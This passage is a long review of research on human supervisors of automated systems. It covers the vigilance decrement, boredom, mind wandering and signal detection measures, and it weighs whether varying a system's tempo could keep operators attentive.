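# Keeping human supervisors attentive: vigilance, boredom and mind wandering under monotony, and the case for varying system tempo

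## What supervising an automated system asks of attention

Supervisory control is work in which a person monitors an automated system and occasionally steps in. Airline crews do it for much of a long flight, operators of power stations and military drones do it for whole shifts, and people who oversee AI systems now do it too. Little happens most of the time, and during these periods people miss rare events, get bored and think about other things. Designers have mostly responded with better displays and alarms. A less common proposal is to vary the system's tempo during a shift, so that events or requests for action come faster, slower or less predictably.

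A supervisory shift can demand very little. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) experiment reported in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) put nine students in charge of four simulated unmanned vehicles each for a four-hour session. The vehicles handled their own speed and heading, while the student marked places on a map for them to search. The whole session had six targets, and the student had to destroy the three that were hostile. Required tasks took up 2.1% of the session, or about five minutes. The students spent 14.6% of it, about 35 minutes, working the controls, mainly because they gave the vehicles instructions that the mission did not need. Neither figure includes time spent just looking at the screen, which was most of the job. Each student also had snacks, a second monitor for private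 use, and two other people in the room to talk to.

MIT News reported in 2012 that Predator drone operators work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time watching and waiting. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes a related simulation in which participants were distracted for almost half of a four-hour session.

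### Why automation leaves people the watching

In the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, which Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote, the operator gives the computer instructions intermittently but receives information from it continuously. Between instructions, the computer closes the control loop by itself, reading the sensors and moving the machinery.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote the classic account of what this does to the operator. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

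People are bad at checking automated systems. Bainbridge drew on Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed, and an operator will not closely monitor an alarm that has worked for years. Some plants make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge commented that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

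Even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because the plant installed it to make certain decisions faster and more accurately than a person can. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Taking over is also difficult, because manual skill fades without use and an operator who has only been watching lacks a detailed picture of the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants, she noted, sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that picture. She called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one plant where the night shift switched the process to manual when no managers were present.

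Bainbridge's half-hour limit is best read as a generalization from laboratory watches, and researchers still dispute how closely those watches resemble real work. Wohleber (2019) sets out two positions in *Vigilance and Automation*. Peter Hancock attributes the decline in detection to typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control, and which operational settings need not copy. Joel Warm and his colleagues hold that automation makes the decline more likely because it turns operators into monitors, however good the display is. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, lean towards Warm's view, citing declines in automated driving and military monitoring, though they agree with Hancock that laboratory tasks should be more realistic. The choice of remedy depends on which view is right, since a well-designed task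 might remove most of the problem on Hancock's view, while on Warm's the remedy has to change what the operator does, or when.

### Five states that are easy to confuse

An operator who misses a fault may have been tired from watching, bored, thinking about something else, half asleep or confident that the machine was fine. These states overlap, but researchers define and measure them differently, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

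Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare but important events over a long period. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection, or the slowing of responses, as a watch goes on. Experimenters measure it by comparing early blocks of the watch with late ones. Someone who misses a third of the faults throughout the watch is performing poorly but shows no decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues complain that many studies report only an average for the whole task, which makes it impossible to tell a decrement from consistently poor performance. They also distinguish vigilance from arousal, a general bodily readiness to react that is not directed at anything specific.

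Boredom is a feeling, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. *The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2012) defines it as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity." By this definition, a person who is happy to sit and do nothing is not bored. Some questionnaires measure how bored a person is now. In one simulated radar task, described in the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, participants rated their boredom, strain and attentiveness before and after an hour of watching. Other questionnaires, such as the 28-item Boredom Proneness Scale that the MIT students filled in, measure how easily a person gets bored in general, so their scores give little information about a particular shift.

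Mind wandering is thought that has drifted from the task to something unrelated. It often accompanies boredom, but Martarelli and Baillifard (2024), in *Mind-wandering as an exploratory response to boredom*, distinguish the two. Boredom is unpleasant and effortful and makes time drag, whereas mind wandering takes little effort, can be pleasant, and seems to make time pass faster. Martarelli and Baillifard suggest that people let their minds wander, sometimes deliberately, because they are bored and cannot leave, but say the direction of causation remains open. If their suggestion is right, mind wandering could make a shift more bearable while making supervisors worse at monitoring the system.

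The standard measure of mind wandering is the thought probe, which interrupts people to ask what they were just thinking about. Off-task answers predict poorer performance, according to *Building a construct-valid battery of performance and self-report indicators of sustained attention*. But rates from different studies are hard to compare because the answer options differ. *Are the correlates of mind wandering consistent across younger and older adults?* offered eight options in most of its tasks and counted six as mind wandering, including attention to things in the testing room. *The role of mood and arousal in the effect of background music* offered four, with separate categories for distraction by the surroundings and a blank mind. A participant listening to a noisy fan would therefore count as mind wandering in the eight-option study but not in the four-option one.

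The timing of probes matters too. In *Mind wandering on command*, spontaneous mind wandering was more frequent when the gaps between probes were longer, while deliberate mind wandering hardly changed. This complicates research on tempo, since each probe breaks the monotony. The MIT researchers avoided interruptions by filming their students, and coded them as distracted when they were not in a position to see the interface. But this method would count students as attentive if they stared at the screen while thinking about something else.

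Sleepiness, the pressure towards sleep, can be rated on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A common objective test is the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, in which a person responds as quickly as possible to a stimulus that appears at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. *Electrodermal Activity Is Sensitive to Sleep Deprivation* used the scale and a ten-minute version of the test. Researchers often count lapses, which are responses slower than half a second. *Evidence for widespread alterations in cortical microstructure* describes this count as more sensitive to sleep loss than the average response time. Despite its name, the test does not isolate vigilance. Sleep researchers use it to detect sleep loss and attention researchers use it to study the vigilance decrement, so a slow response could come from either.

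Monotony can itself make people sleepier. In *Driving Fatigue Onset and Visual Attention*, the average sleepiness rating of drivers who became mentally fatigued rose from 3 before a monotonous simulated drive to almost 5 after it, where 5 means neither alert nor sleepy.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. An operator can be complacent while wide awake and busy with something else. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) define it as occurring when a person monitoring automation checks it less often than they should and the system performs worse as a result. Researchers can therefore record how often operators look at the underlying data and how many automation failures they miss. It is harder to determine how often operators should check. If a machine fails once in ten thousand operations,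 checking it rarely may be a sensible use of time, and a single missed failure does not prove otherwise. Some critics dismiss complacency as a "folk" concept with little scientific basis, along with mental workload, trust and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you). By Wang and Pinto's account, the rebuttal they cite offers evidence for the other three concepts but none for complacency.

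### Missing a signal and declining to report it

In this field, a signal is the rare event that the watcher must report, such as a fault or a threat. A watcher can miss a signal because it looked like a harmless event, or because it looked suspicious but not suspicious enough to report. Signal detection theory separates these two causes using hits (correct reports of signals) and false alarms (reports of harmless events).

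The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence. Harmless events give less on average and signals give more, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, and so expresses how well the watcher can tell signals from harmless events. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the watcher demands before reporting. It is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the averages and positive when the watcher is more cautious. If both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal width, then

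d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 0.99 and 16% about −0.99.

Suppose an operator inspects 1,100 drone images in each part of a watch, of which 100 contain a hostile vehicle and 1,000 do not. Signals are usually much rarer. The first row below shows the start of the watch, and the other two show different ways it might continue.

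| Part of the watch | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 84 (84%) | 160 (16%) | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, if the operator grows cautious | 69 (69%) | 70 (7%) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, if the operator discriminates less well | 69 (69%) | 310 (31%) | 1.0 | 0 |

For the cautious operator, 69% converts to 0.50 and 7% to −1.48, so d′ is 1.98, almost the same as at the start. The two values sum to −0.98, and c is half of that with the sign reversed, or about 0.5. For the operator who discriminates less well, 31% converts to −0.50, so d′ is 1.0, half of what it was at the start.

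The operator misses 31 vehicles in both of the later cases, so a study that counted only misses would record the same decrement. But the two cases need different remedies. Clearer images should help the operator whose d′ has fallen. The cautious operator can still tell vehicles from empty ground about as well as before, and needs a reason to report doubtful cases, such as more frequent signals or a higher penalty for missing one. Caution is not always a mistake. In this example it adds 15 misses and prevents 90 false alarms, which is worse overall if each miss is an attack but possibly better if each false alarm stops a production line. According to the National Academies, the decrement is often a change of criterion, perhaps because people learn during the watch how rare signals are.

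These calculations need many events and a countable set of harmless ones. A four-hour session with six targets supplies neither. This is partly why studies of simulated shifts tend to report response times, mission scores and coded video, and why their results provide little evidence of whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed.

### Ways to vary the tempo

Tempo variation is a deliberate change over time in how fast, how regularly or how often a system presents events or asks for action. "Over time" excludes a good deal of relevant-looking research. An experiment that gives one group a slow display and another group a fast one compares two constant tempos, and is only indirect evidence about a display that changes speed during a shift. The changes that people have proposed or tried take several forms:

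- Changing the event rate, which is how many events of any kind, signals and harmless ones together, appear per minute. A display might show 5 events a minute for a while and then 30.
- Changing the regularity of events at the same average rate. Five events a minute can arrive exactly 12 seconds apart or at unpredictable moments. With regular timing, the National Academies note, people can rest between events. Irregular timing takes those rests away.
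- Varying the rate of alerts. The underlying system runs as before, but sounds or messages call for the operator's attention more often at some times than at others. The MIT students heard doorbell-like chimes whose number rose and fell in a cycle set in advance, regardless of what the vehicles were doing.
- Inserting extra signals, such as test faults, so that there is more to find. Bainbridge mentions this as a frequent suggestion and warns against doing it by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting the system.
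- Alternating automated with manual work. Adaptive automation does this by passing tasks to and from the operator according to a schedule, the workload or the operator's state. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. Her purpose was to preserve skill, and whether such periods also keep people attentive is a separate question.

The event rate is hard to change on its own. An hour at 5 events a minute contains 300 events, and an hour at 30 a minute contains 1,800. With six signals in the hour, one event in 50 is a signal at the slow rate and one in 300 at the fast rate. Keeping the proportion at one in 50 at the fast rate would take 36 signals, which would raise the signal rate (signals per unit of time) sixfold. An experimenter who changes the event rate therefore has to change either the proportion of signals or the signal rate, and the choice can affect how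 willing people are to report a signal.

Salience is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings. Making a signal brighter, louder or longer increases its salience without changing the tempo. The National Academies describe an experiment in which the sounds abruptly became louder halfway through the session, after which people detected more signals for the rest of it. Sudden changes in loudness and in pace may both help by being new, but a result for one is not evidence that the other works.

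Redesigning a display usually adds one improvement that stays the same all shift. A designer might put a reference image beside each item, so that the operator need not remember the standard, or pair a visual signal with a sound. Bainbridge discussed a screen that shows the currently acceptable range for each reading, but doubted that it would solve the problem. She argued that the operator will not watch the screen if the computer hardly ever fails.

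## Laboratory watches: how detection falls and why

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators had long training and every reason to try hard, as the National Academies point out, but the longer they watched, the more blips they overlooked. Mackworth built a simplified version of the job in the laboratory. Much of the later research on this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, grew out of his work, including a long debate about what declines during a watch and why. The competing explanations imply different answers about whether changing the tempo should help.

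### Mackworth's clock test

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the apparatus. A 6-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, moved in a circle over a plain white surface. It moved one step every second but occasionally jumped two steps at once, and participants had to report these double jumps. There were 12 in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements, and each was brief.

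The longest watch lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies. Watches with other tasks tend to follow a similar course. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, plots curves from three laboratories. In one, watchers began by detecting about 85% of signals and ended at about 75%. In the other two, they began at around 70% and ended slightly above 50%. Even fresh watchers therefore missed a fair number of signals. These smooth curves are group averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues warn that individual watchers rarely follow them closely.

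Mackworth tried several ways of keeping detection up. Participants who rested for half an hour after their first half hour of watching recovered fully. Noyes, in a short history of the field, adds that shorter working periods and feedback helped, as did amphetamines in the short term. Another group watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply after an hour, when a single message encouraged them to try harder.

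Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told these participants to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference to their performance.

Klein and Feltmate summarize these results by saying that an interruption such as a telephone call reduced the decrement, while urging people to be attentive had no effect. But the telephone message also urged people to try harder. The call came from a person and interrupted the watch, whereas the danger-zone group received its instructions in advance. Mackworth's results cannot separate the effects of the urging, the personal contact and the interruption. A change in a system's tempo would also interrupt the watch, but without a voice or a request to try harder, so the telephone result only weakly supports varying the tempo.

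### Do watchers see less or report less?

Mackworth's counts of detections don't show whether his watchers saw fewer signals or reported fewer of the ones they saw. Klein and Feltmate recount that researchers began separating the two in the early 1960s and immediately disagreed.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded in 1963 that watchers grew more cautious while their sensitivity held steady. But detections had not fallen in that study, which left a gap in the evidence. In 1965 they tried again with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds. The signal was a slightly brighter flash, and after every flash participants had to say whether it was a signal and whether they were sure. Broadbent and Gregory again found no sign of a fall in sensitivity (d′).

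Jane Mackworth and Taylor, also writing in 1963, reached the opposite conclusion. They used a clock hand that moved steadily and occasionally paused. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on, even when participants had to choose between alternatives, a procedure in which their willingness to report a signal makes no difference.

Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity (d′) might decline only when the task required difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this very unlikely. Mackworth and Taylor saw the decline in both easy and hard versions of their task, with d′ from 3.0 to 1.0, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range. In a more informative later experiment, Jane Mackworth compared her smoothly moving clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping one, and d′ fell only on the smooth clock. The decrement Norman Mackworth found with the jumping clock,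 the most famous in the field, may therefore have had little to do with sensitivity.

Reviews disagreed about how much of the decline in detections comes from growing caution and how much from falling sensitivity. In 1977 John Swets concluded that caution almost always accounted for part of the decline and often for all of it. Where sensitivity did fall, it fell by about 20%. Raja Parasuraman then concluded that sensitivity fell only in tasks where events came quickly and the watcher had to remember the standard for judging them. But when Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies in 1995, they found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71.

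#### The trouble with very few false alarms

In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that many of these apparent losses of sensitivity came from the way sensitivity is calculated. A watcher who grows cautious should make fewer hits and fewer false alarms, but in most vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms from the start. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that the false-alarm rate can therefore hardly fall, so only the hits go down and growing caution looks just like lost sensitivity.

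Suppose an operator reports 84 of 100 signals early in a watch and 69 of 100 later, with no false alarms among 1,000 harmless events in each part. The formula for d′ does not work with a rate of zero, so researchers often count zero false alarms as half of one. That gives a rate of 0.05%, or a z-score of −3.29. The z-scores for the hit rates are 0.99 and 0.50, so d′ falls from 4.28 (0.99 + 3.29) to 3.79 (0.50 + 3.29). This looks like a loss of about half a unit of sensitivity, but the operator may only have become more cautious.

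Thomson and his colleagues tested their argument with a task in which participants responded to words for four-legged creatures. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another, some were lures, words for creatures without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets. Lures appeared as often as targets. Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the researchers analysed all the non-targets together. The loss disappeared when they compared targets with lures alone, but the shift towards caution remained.

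Fraulini et al. (2017) replied in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, stressing that tasks differ in how much they demand of working memory. Some tasks show the watcher everything needed for the comparison, while others require the watcher to remember a standard, and a high event rate adds to the load. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and his colleagues passed over much of the older research. Recognizing a word for an animal also requires no remembered brightness or length, so the experiment does not seem to have tested the kind of task in which Parasuraman expected sensitivity to fall. It shows that the artifact can happen, but that is not enough to dismiss every recorded loss.

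#### Lapses

A watcher may also stop attending altogether for a while. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, but standard signal detection measures don't account for it. An operator who reports 84% of signals and 16% of harmless events when paying attention has a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion of 0. If this operator stops attending for a fifth of the watch and reports nothing during that time, the rates drop to 67% and 13%, which give a d′ of about 1.6 and a criterion of about 0.35. A researcher would record a loss of sensitivity and a shift towards caution, even though the operator's sensitivity and criterion while paying attention had not changed.

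McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated three possible causes of falling detection. They presented events of many different strengths and plotted how often the watcher reported a signal at each strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A watcher who becomes more cautious shifts the whole curve sideways, and one who becomes less sensitive to differences in strength makes it less steep. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person misses even obvious signals, and guesses during lapses raise the bottom. In 99 young adults, they found evidence of more caution, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last part of a watch than in the first.

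The claim that sensitivity falls has held up least well. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021), an online replication, found decisive evidence for lapses and strong evidence for caution, but only anecdotal evidence for a loss of sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint on a similar task, reports changes in caution, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, found that caution and lapses explained most of the decline.

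Yamani and McCarley took part in much of this work, so a reanalysis by another group is useful. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, fitted the same kind of curve to data from 553 people who had done a different task. An earlier analysis of that task had found a highly significant fall in sensitivity. According to Klein and Feltmate, the new method found evidence for lapses instead.

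Most of these experiments asked people to judge simple visual features. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, used a task closer to reading instruments. Participants imagined that they were monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit readings and judged whether the set as a whole indicated an attack, which it did on a fifth of trials. Over 12 minutes, lapses among the 180 people analyzed rose from about 5% of trials to about 7%, and people who lapsed became less likely to guess that there was an attack. But their criterion did not change, and their estimates of the readings became a little more precise. The proportion of attacks they detected fell by about one percentage point, too little to count as a decrement. However, the task was short, and few supervisors see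 faults as often as one reading in five.

Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, asked participants to judge whether each image in a continuous stream stayed on the screen for the usual 1.64 seconds or for a longer 2.04 seconds. Because every image called for an answer, and a person who had stopped attending would often give none, the researchers could count lapses separately from wrong answers. The main result was a steady rise in the criterion with no reliable change in d′. Missing answers became more common, but they did not explain this result.

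Recent evidence suggests that missed signals usually result from caution and lapses. Klein and Feltmate still consider it unwarranted to rule out sensitivity losses altogether, and recommend repeating the older comparisons of task types with methods that avoid the artifacts. That seems right, particularly for tasks in which events come quickly and must be compared with a remembered standard, where the original case for a loss was strongest.

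### Learning how rare signals are

Craig attributes the growing caution to probability matching, the tendency to report signals about as often as one believes they occur. People start a watch expecting too many signals, so they report too many, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are.

Craig tracked this with the ratio of all reports, right or wrong, to actual signals. The drone operator in the earlier worked example had 100 hostile vehicles to find and made 244 reports at the start of the watch, a ratio of 2.4. The cautious version of that operator later made 139 reports, lowering the ratio to 1.4, while the version who discriminated less well made 379, raising it to 3.8. Probability matching predicts a fall in the ratio, not a rise. In the 30 published studies Craig reviewed, the ratio tended to start above 1 and fall towards it.

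The National Academies report that, in training experiments, people who practice with frequent signals detect more of them in later sessions than people who practice with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in those sessions. Their expectations about how often signals appear seem to carry over.

Experienced watchers decline too, which is a difficulty for this account. Broadbent (1958), in *Perception and Communication*, pointed out that radar operators and industrial inspectors got worse within each spell of work, although they must have known how rare signals were. Broadbent thought that expectancy explained a low average detection rate better than a decline. Two of Mackworth's results also fit the account poorly. His participants recovered after half an hour's rest, which gave them no new information about the signal rate. The danger-zone group heard that more signals were coming, but did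 not improve. Probability matching probably explains much of the decline among people new to a task, and less of it among professionals.

### Too little stimulation

The arousal account holds that the nervous system needs varied stimulation to work efficiently, and a pointer moving over a white surface provides very little. Broadbent describes experiments in Montreal in the 1950s in which volunteers stayed alone in a small room, wearing goggles and gloves that cut off most sensation. They were paid well but did not want to stay long, and their scores on a number of tests fell considerably. The effects of stimulants also support the account. Amphetamines helped Mackworth's watchers, and Klein and Feltmate describe experiments in which stimulants reversed a similar decline in rats and caffeine reduced one in jumping spiders.

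But extra stimulation does not reliably help. In two experiments that Broadbent discusses, participants stayed physically active by pressing a key for every harmless event, but their detection declined as much as before. Loud noise made performance worse. People who watched a set of twenty dials showed no decline in detection, although the dials were no more stimulating than the clock. Broadbent considered whether the theory might work better if *change* in stimulation mattered rather than the amount. This version is the most encouraging for tempo variation, but it does not explain the result with the dials.

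A related idea is habituation, the brain's weakening response to a repeated stimulus. A watcher who has habituated to hundreds of harmless events may also respond weakly to a signal that resembles them. In support, Michael Posner published a graph in the 1970s in which detection and the brain's electrical responses both varied with the interval between stimuli. Klein and Feltmate found that he had not marked the two sets of data as coming from different experiments. The detections came from people watching a display, and the brain responses from people listening to sounds. The resemblance is suggestive, but nobody had measured both in the same watchers.

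### Too much work

Resource depletion theory starts from the opposite premise, that watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention, which people cannot replenish while they are still watching. It has been the dominant theory for some time. Its best evidence is that harder tasks often produce steeper declines. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance began to fall from the first signal. Hemmerich and colleagues add that sleep loss makes the decline worse, especially when the task is demanding.

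Harder tasks do not always have this effect. The National Academies describe experiments by Jack Adams and his associates in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. They missed plenty of signals, but their performance declined little or not at all. In the network-monitoring task, participants had to average four numbers every 1.5 seconds and became slightly more precise.

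Sudden recoveries are a bigger problem for the theory. If Mackworth's watchers had run out of attention after an hour, a telephone message should not have restored it. Rewards can also improve performance, though only briefly. One possible answer is that people have a reserve to draw on. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss a proposal that brain cells use stored glycogen, a form of sugar, when a task seems worth the effort. A reserve could explain the telephone result, but unless someone measures it, it could explain almost any other result too. So far, there is little direct evidence.

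### Attention that goes elsewhere

According to several theories, watchers still have enough attention but stop giving it to the task. In one of these, the mindlessness account, the work is so monotonous and leaves people so little to do that they slip into a routine and respond without thinking. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did better when they had a second task than when they had only an easy one, and others in which a more varied or engaging task improved performance. A second task doesn't always help, though, as Mackworth's telephone group showed.

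Routine can protect performance when detection itself becomes routine. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection was automatic, and those people then performed steadily for the whole session. Only people who had to think about each decision got worse. The mindlessness account therefore depends on a different kind of routine, in which the person keeps performing the task but no longer checks.

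People who do repetitive work without a break occasionally respond very slowly, and this happens more often as they go on. Broadbent believed that in those moments they were briefly taking in something other than the task, an early version of the idea that attention goes somewhere else. In one experiment he compared people who worked at their own speed with people who had to keep up with a machine running at the same average speed. The self-paced workers made up for their slow moments and kept up their output. Those working with the machine lost a response at each slow moment, and their output fell.

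This explains some results that the other theories have trouble explaining. A double jump on the clock is gone in a second, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it, while a needle on a dial stays in the wrong place until someone looks. Broadbent cites an experiment in which the decrement appeared or disappeared depending on how long the signal stayed visible. Lapses should therefore cause fewer missed faults when the fault indication stays on until someone acknowledges it, whatever the tempo.

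According to mind wandering theories, attention shifts to the person's own thoughts. Rising lapse rates fit this well but do not prove it, because a noise in the room or a few seconds of sleep would produce the same lapses.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed resource control theory in 2015 to explain why attention shifts from the task to mind wandering. In their view, the amount of attention stays constant, and people's minds wander by default. Keeping attention on the task takes executive control, the ability to hold a goal in mind and resist distraction, and this control weakens as the watch goes on.

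*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory with data from 589 people who had done a 33-minute task. On most trials, participants reported which way an arrow pointed and ignored the arrows beside it. The researchers measured executive control by how much neighboring arrows pointing the other way slowed people down or led them into errors. Other trials tested vigilance, for example by shifting the central arrow slightly up or down. Vigilance and executive control tended to decline together, as the theory requires, but the correlations were small, and one of the main measures of change in executive control was very unreliable.

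The results of two earlier tests had counted against the theory. In one, researchers found no change in executive control over time, although the task was poorly suited to producing a vigilance decrement. In the other, researchers tired out people's executive control before the watch, but those people performed no worse than anyone else. The theory also explains little about why control weakens.

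According to the opportunity cost model, people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about, mostly without realizing it, and over time their attention shifts from a dull task to the alternatives. This would explain the effects of rewards. Hemmerich and colleagues also mention that readers of mammograms, for whom a miss could mean an undetected cancer, did not lose sensitivity over time. But researchers can rarely measure how much a watcher values the alternatives, so the model is easier to apply after an experiment than before one.

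### Whether mind wandering causes the decline

If mind wandering causes missed signals, people whose minds wander more as a task goes on should also show the largest drops in performance. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, using a ten-minute online task with 310 undergraduates. Digits appeared for a quarter of a second each, and students pressed the space bar for every digit except 3, which came up 15 times among 295 others. The task was also interrupted 15 times by a question about where the student's attention had just been, answered on a scale from 1 (completely on-task) to 5 (completely off-task).

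Accuracy fell by 6.9% from the first third of the task to the last, and mind wandering ratings rose by 26%, though from a low starting point of 1.44. Response times also became more erratic. Each student's change in accuracy correlated with their change in mind wandering at about −0.48, which suggests that the two changes shared about a quarter of their variation. The correlation between mind wandering and erratic response times was 0.38.

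Schwartzman and colleagues' study cannot establish their conclusion that mind wandering contributes to the decrement, because they did not manipulate how much the students' minds wandered. A third factor, such as sleepiness or loss of interest, would probably increase both errors and daydreaming. Students who rated the task as more interesting, or themselves as more motivated, showed a smaller rise in mind wandering and in erratic responding, though not a reliably smaller fall in accuracy. Causation could also run the other way. A student who notices a string of errors might give up and start thinking about something else, or might infer from the errors that their attention had wandered.

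The measurements have problems too. Each third of the task contained only five 3s, so one slip makes a large difference to a student's score. The researchers measured accuracy with A′, an alternative to d′, and simulations by Yamani and McCarley show that A′ can fall when only the criterion has moved. Schwartzman and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the analysis with d′ and with simple accuracy on the 3s, but lapses can distort both measures. Each probe took about seven seconds to answer, which may have given the students small rests.

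The published estimates behind the correlation of −0.48 also give the variance of the students' changes in accuracy as −0.0065. A variance cannot be negative, and the reported correlation comes out only if the minus sign is dropped. This may be a misprint, or the statistical model may not have fit the accuracy scores well. The link is still plausible, since an earlier study of military personnel found a strong association over 20 minutes, but its exact size is uncertain.

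Even a causal link would not show which theory is right. As Schwartzman and colleagues say, performance should fall and mind wandering should rise whether people lose control of their attention or choose to turn it to something better. They suggest making the task harder in one experiment and changing its rewards in another. A researcher interested in tempo could similarly change the pace for half the participants and see whether mind wandering and missed signals both change.

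### What each explanation predicts for a varied tempo

The predictions below are inferences from the theories. They assume that the proportion of signals among all events stays the same.

| Explanation | Faster spells | Slower spells | Variety itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low arousal | Help, up to a point | Harm | Helps, if change keeps people alert |
| Habituation | Harm, because events repeat more often | Help | Helps while the changes still seem new |
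| Resource depletion | Harm | Help | No benefit |
| Mindlessness and mind wandering | Help if they demand more thought | Harm | Helps by breaking up the routine |
| Resource control | Harm if they strain control | Unclear | Helps only if it reminds people of the goal |
| Probability matching | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Under depletion theory, varied tempo could help only if people recovered more during the slow spells than they tired during the fast ones, and a steady, slow pace would help more. Underload accounts, which attribute the decline in detection to boredom and monotony, predict a benefit even when the average pace stays the same. Under the opportunity cost model, a change of pace would help only if it made the task more interesting or worthwhile, which a faster display would not necessarily do.

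Some researchers combine the overload and underload explanations and expect people to do best at a moderate level of demand. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that found this pattern and another that did not. If the pattern holds, varying the tempo could help an operator who has too little to do but harm one whose workload is already about right.

According to probability matching, operators' willingness to report depends on how common signals seem to be. Inserting test faults should therefore make them more willing to report, while changing the pace should not. But operators might learn that the test faults are artificial and keep a separate, lower estimate of how common real faults are.

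An experiment could test depletion against underload with two one-hour watches of 900 events each. One would present events at a constant 15 a minute, and the other would alternate ten-minute spells at 5 a minute and 25 a minute. If watching uses up attention, people should do worst towards the end of the fast spells and improve when the pace drops. If monotony is the problem, they should do worst towards the end of the slow spells and improve when the pace rises. Improvement after both kinds of change would suggest that variety itself helps. With one signal in every 50 events, the slow spells would contain only three signals in the hour, so the researchers would need many participants to tell these patterns apart.

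## Laboratory experiments that change the pace of events

Most laboratory research on tempo compares people who watch a slow display with people who watch a fast one. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett made such a comparison in 1964, and later results mostly agree with theirs. According to the National Academies, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly at a faster event rate, and their performance usually declines more steeply during the watch. Several researchers consider event rate the display feature that most affects vigilance. Only a few experiments have changed the rate partway through a watch.

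### Fast and slow displays

In *Effects of the rate and regularity of background events on sustained attention*, Richter, Senter and Warm (1981) asked 40 students to listen to short tones for an hour and press a button whenever one was slightly louder than the rest. Half the students heard 5 tones a minute and half heard 30, but both groups heard five louder tones in every 20 minutes. The students who heard the slower rate detected 81.7% of the louder tones, and those who heard the faster rate detected 66.7%.

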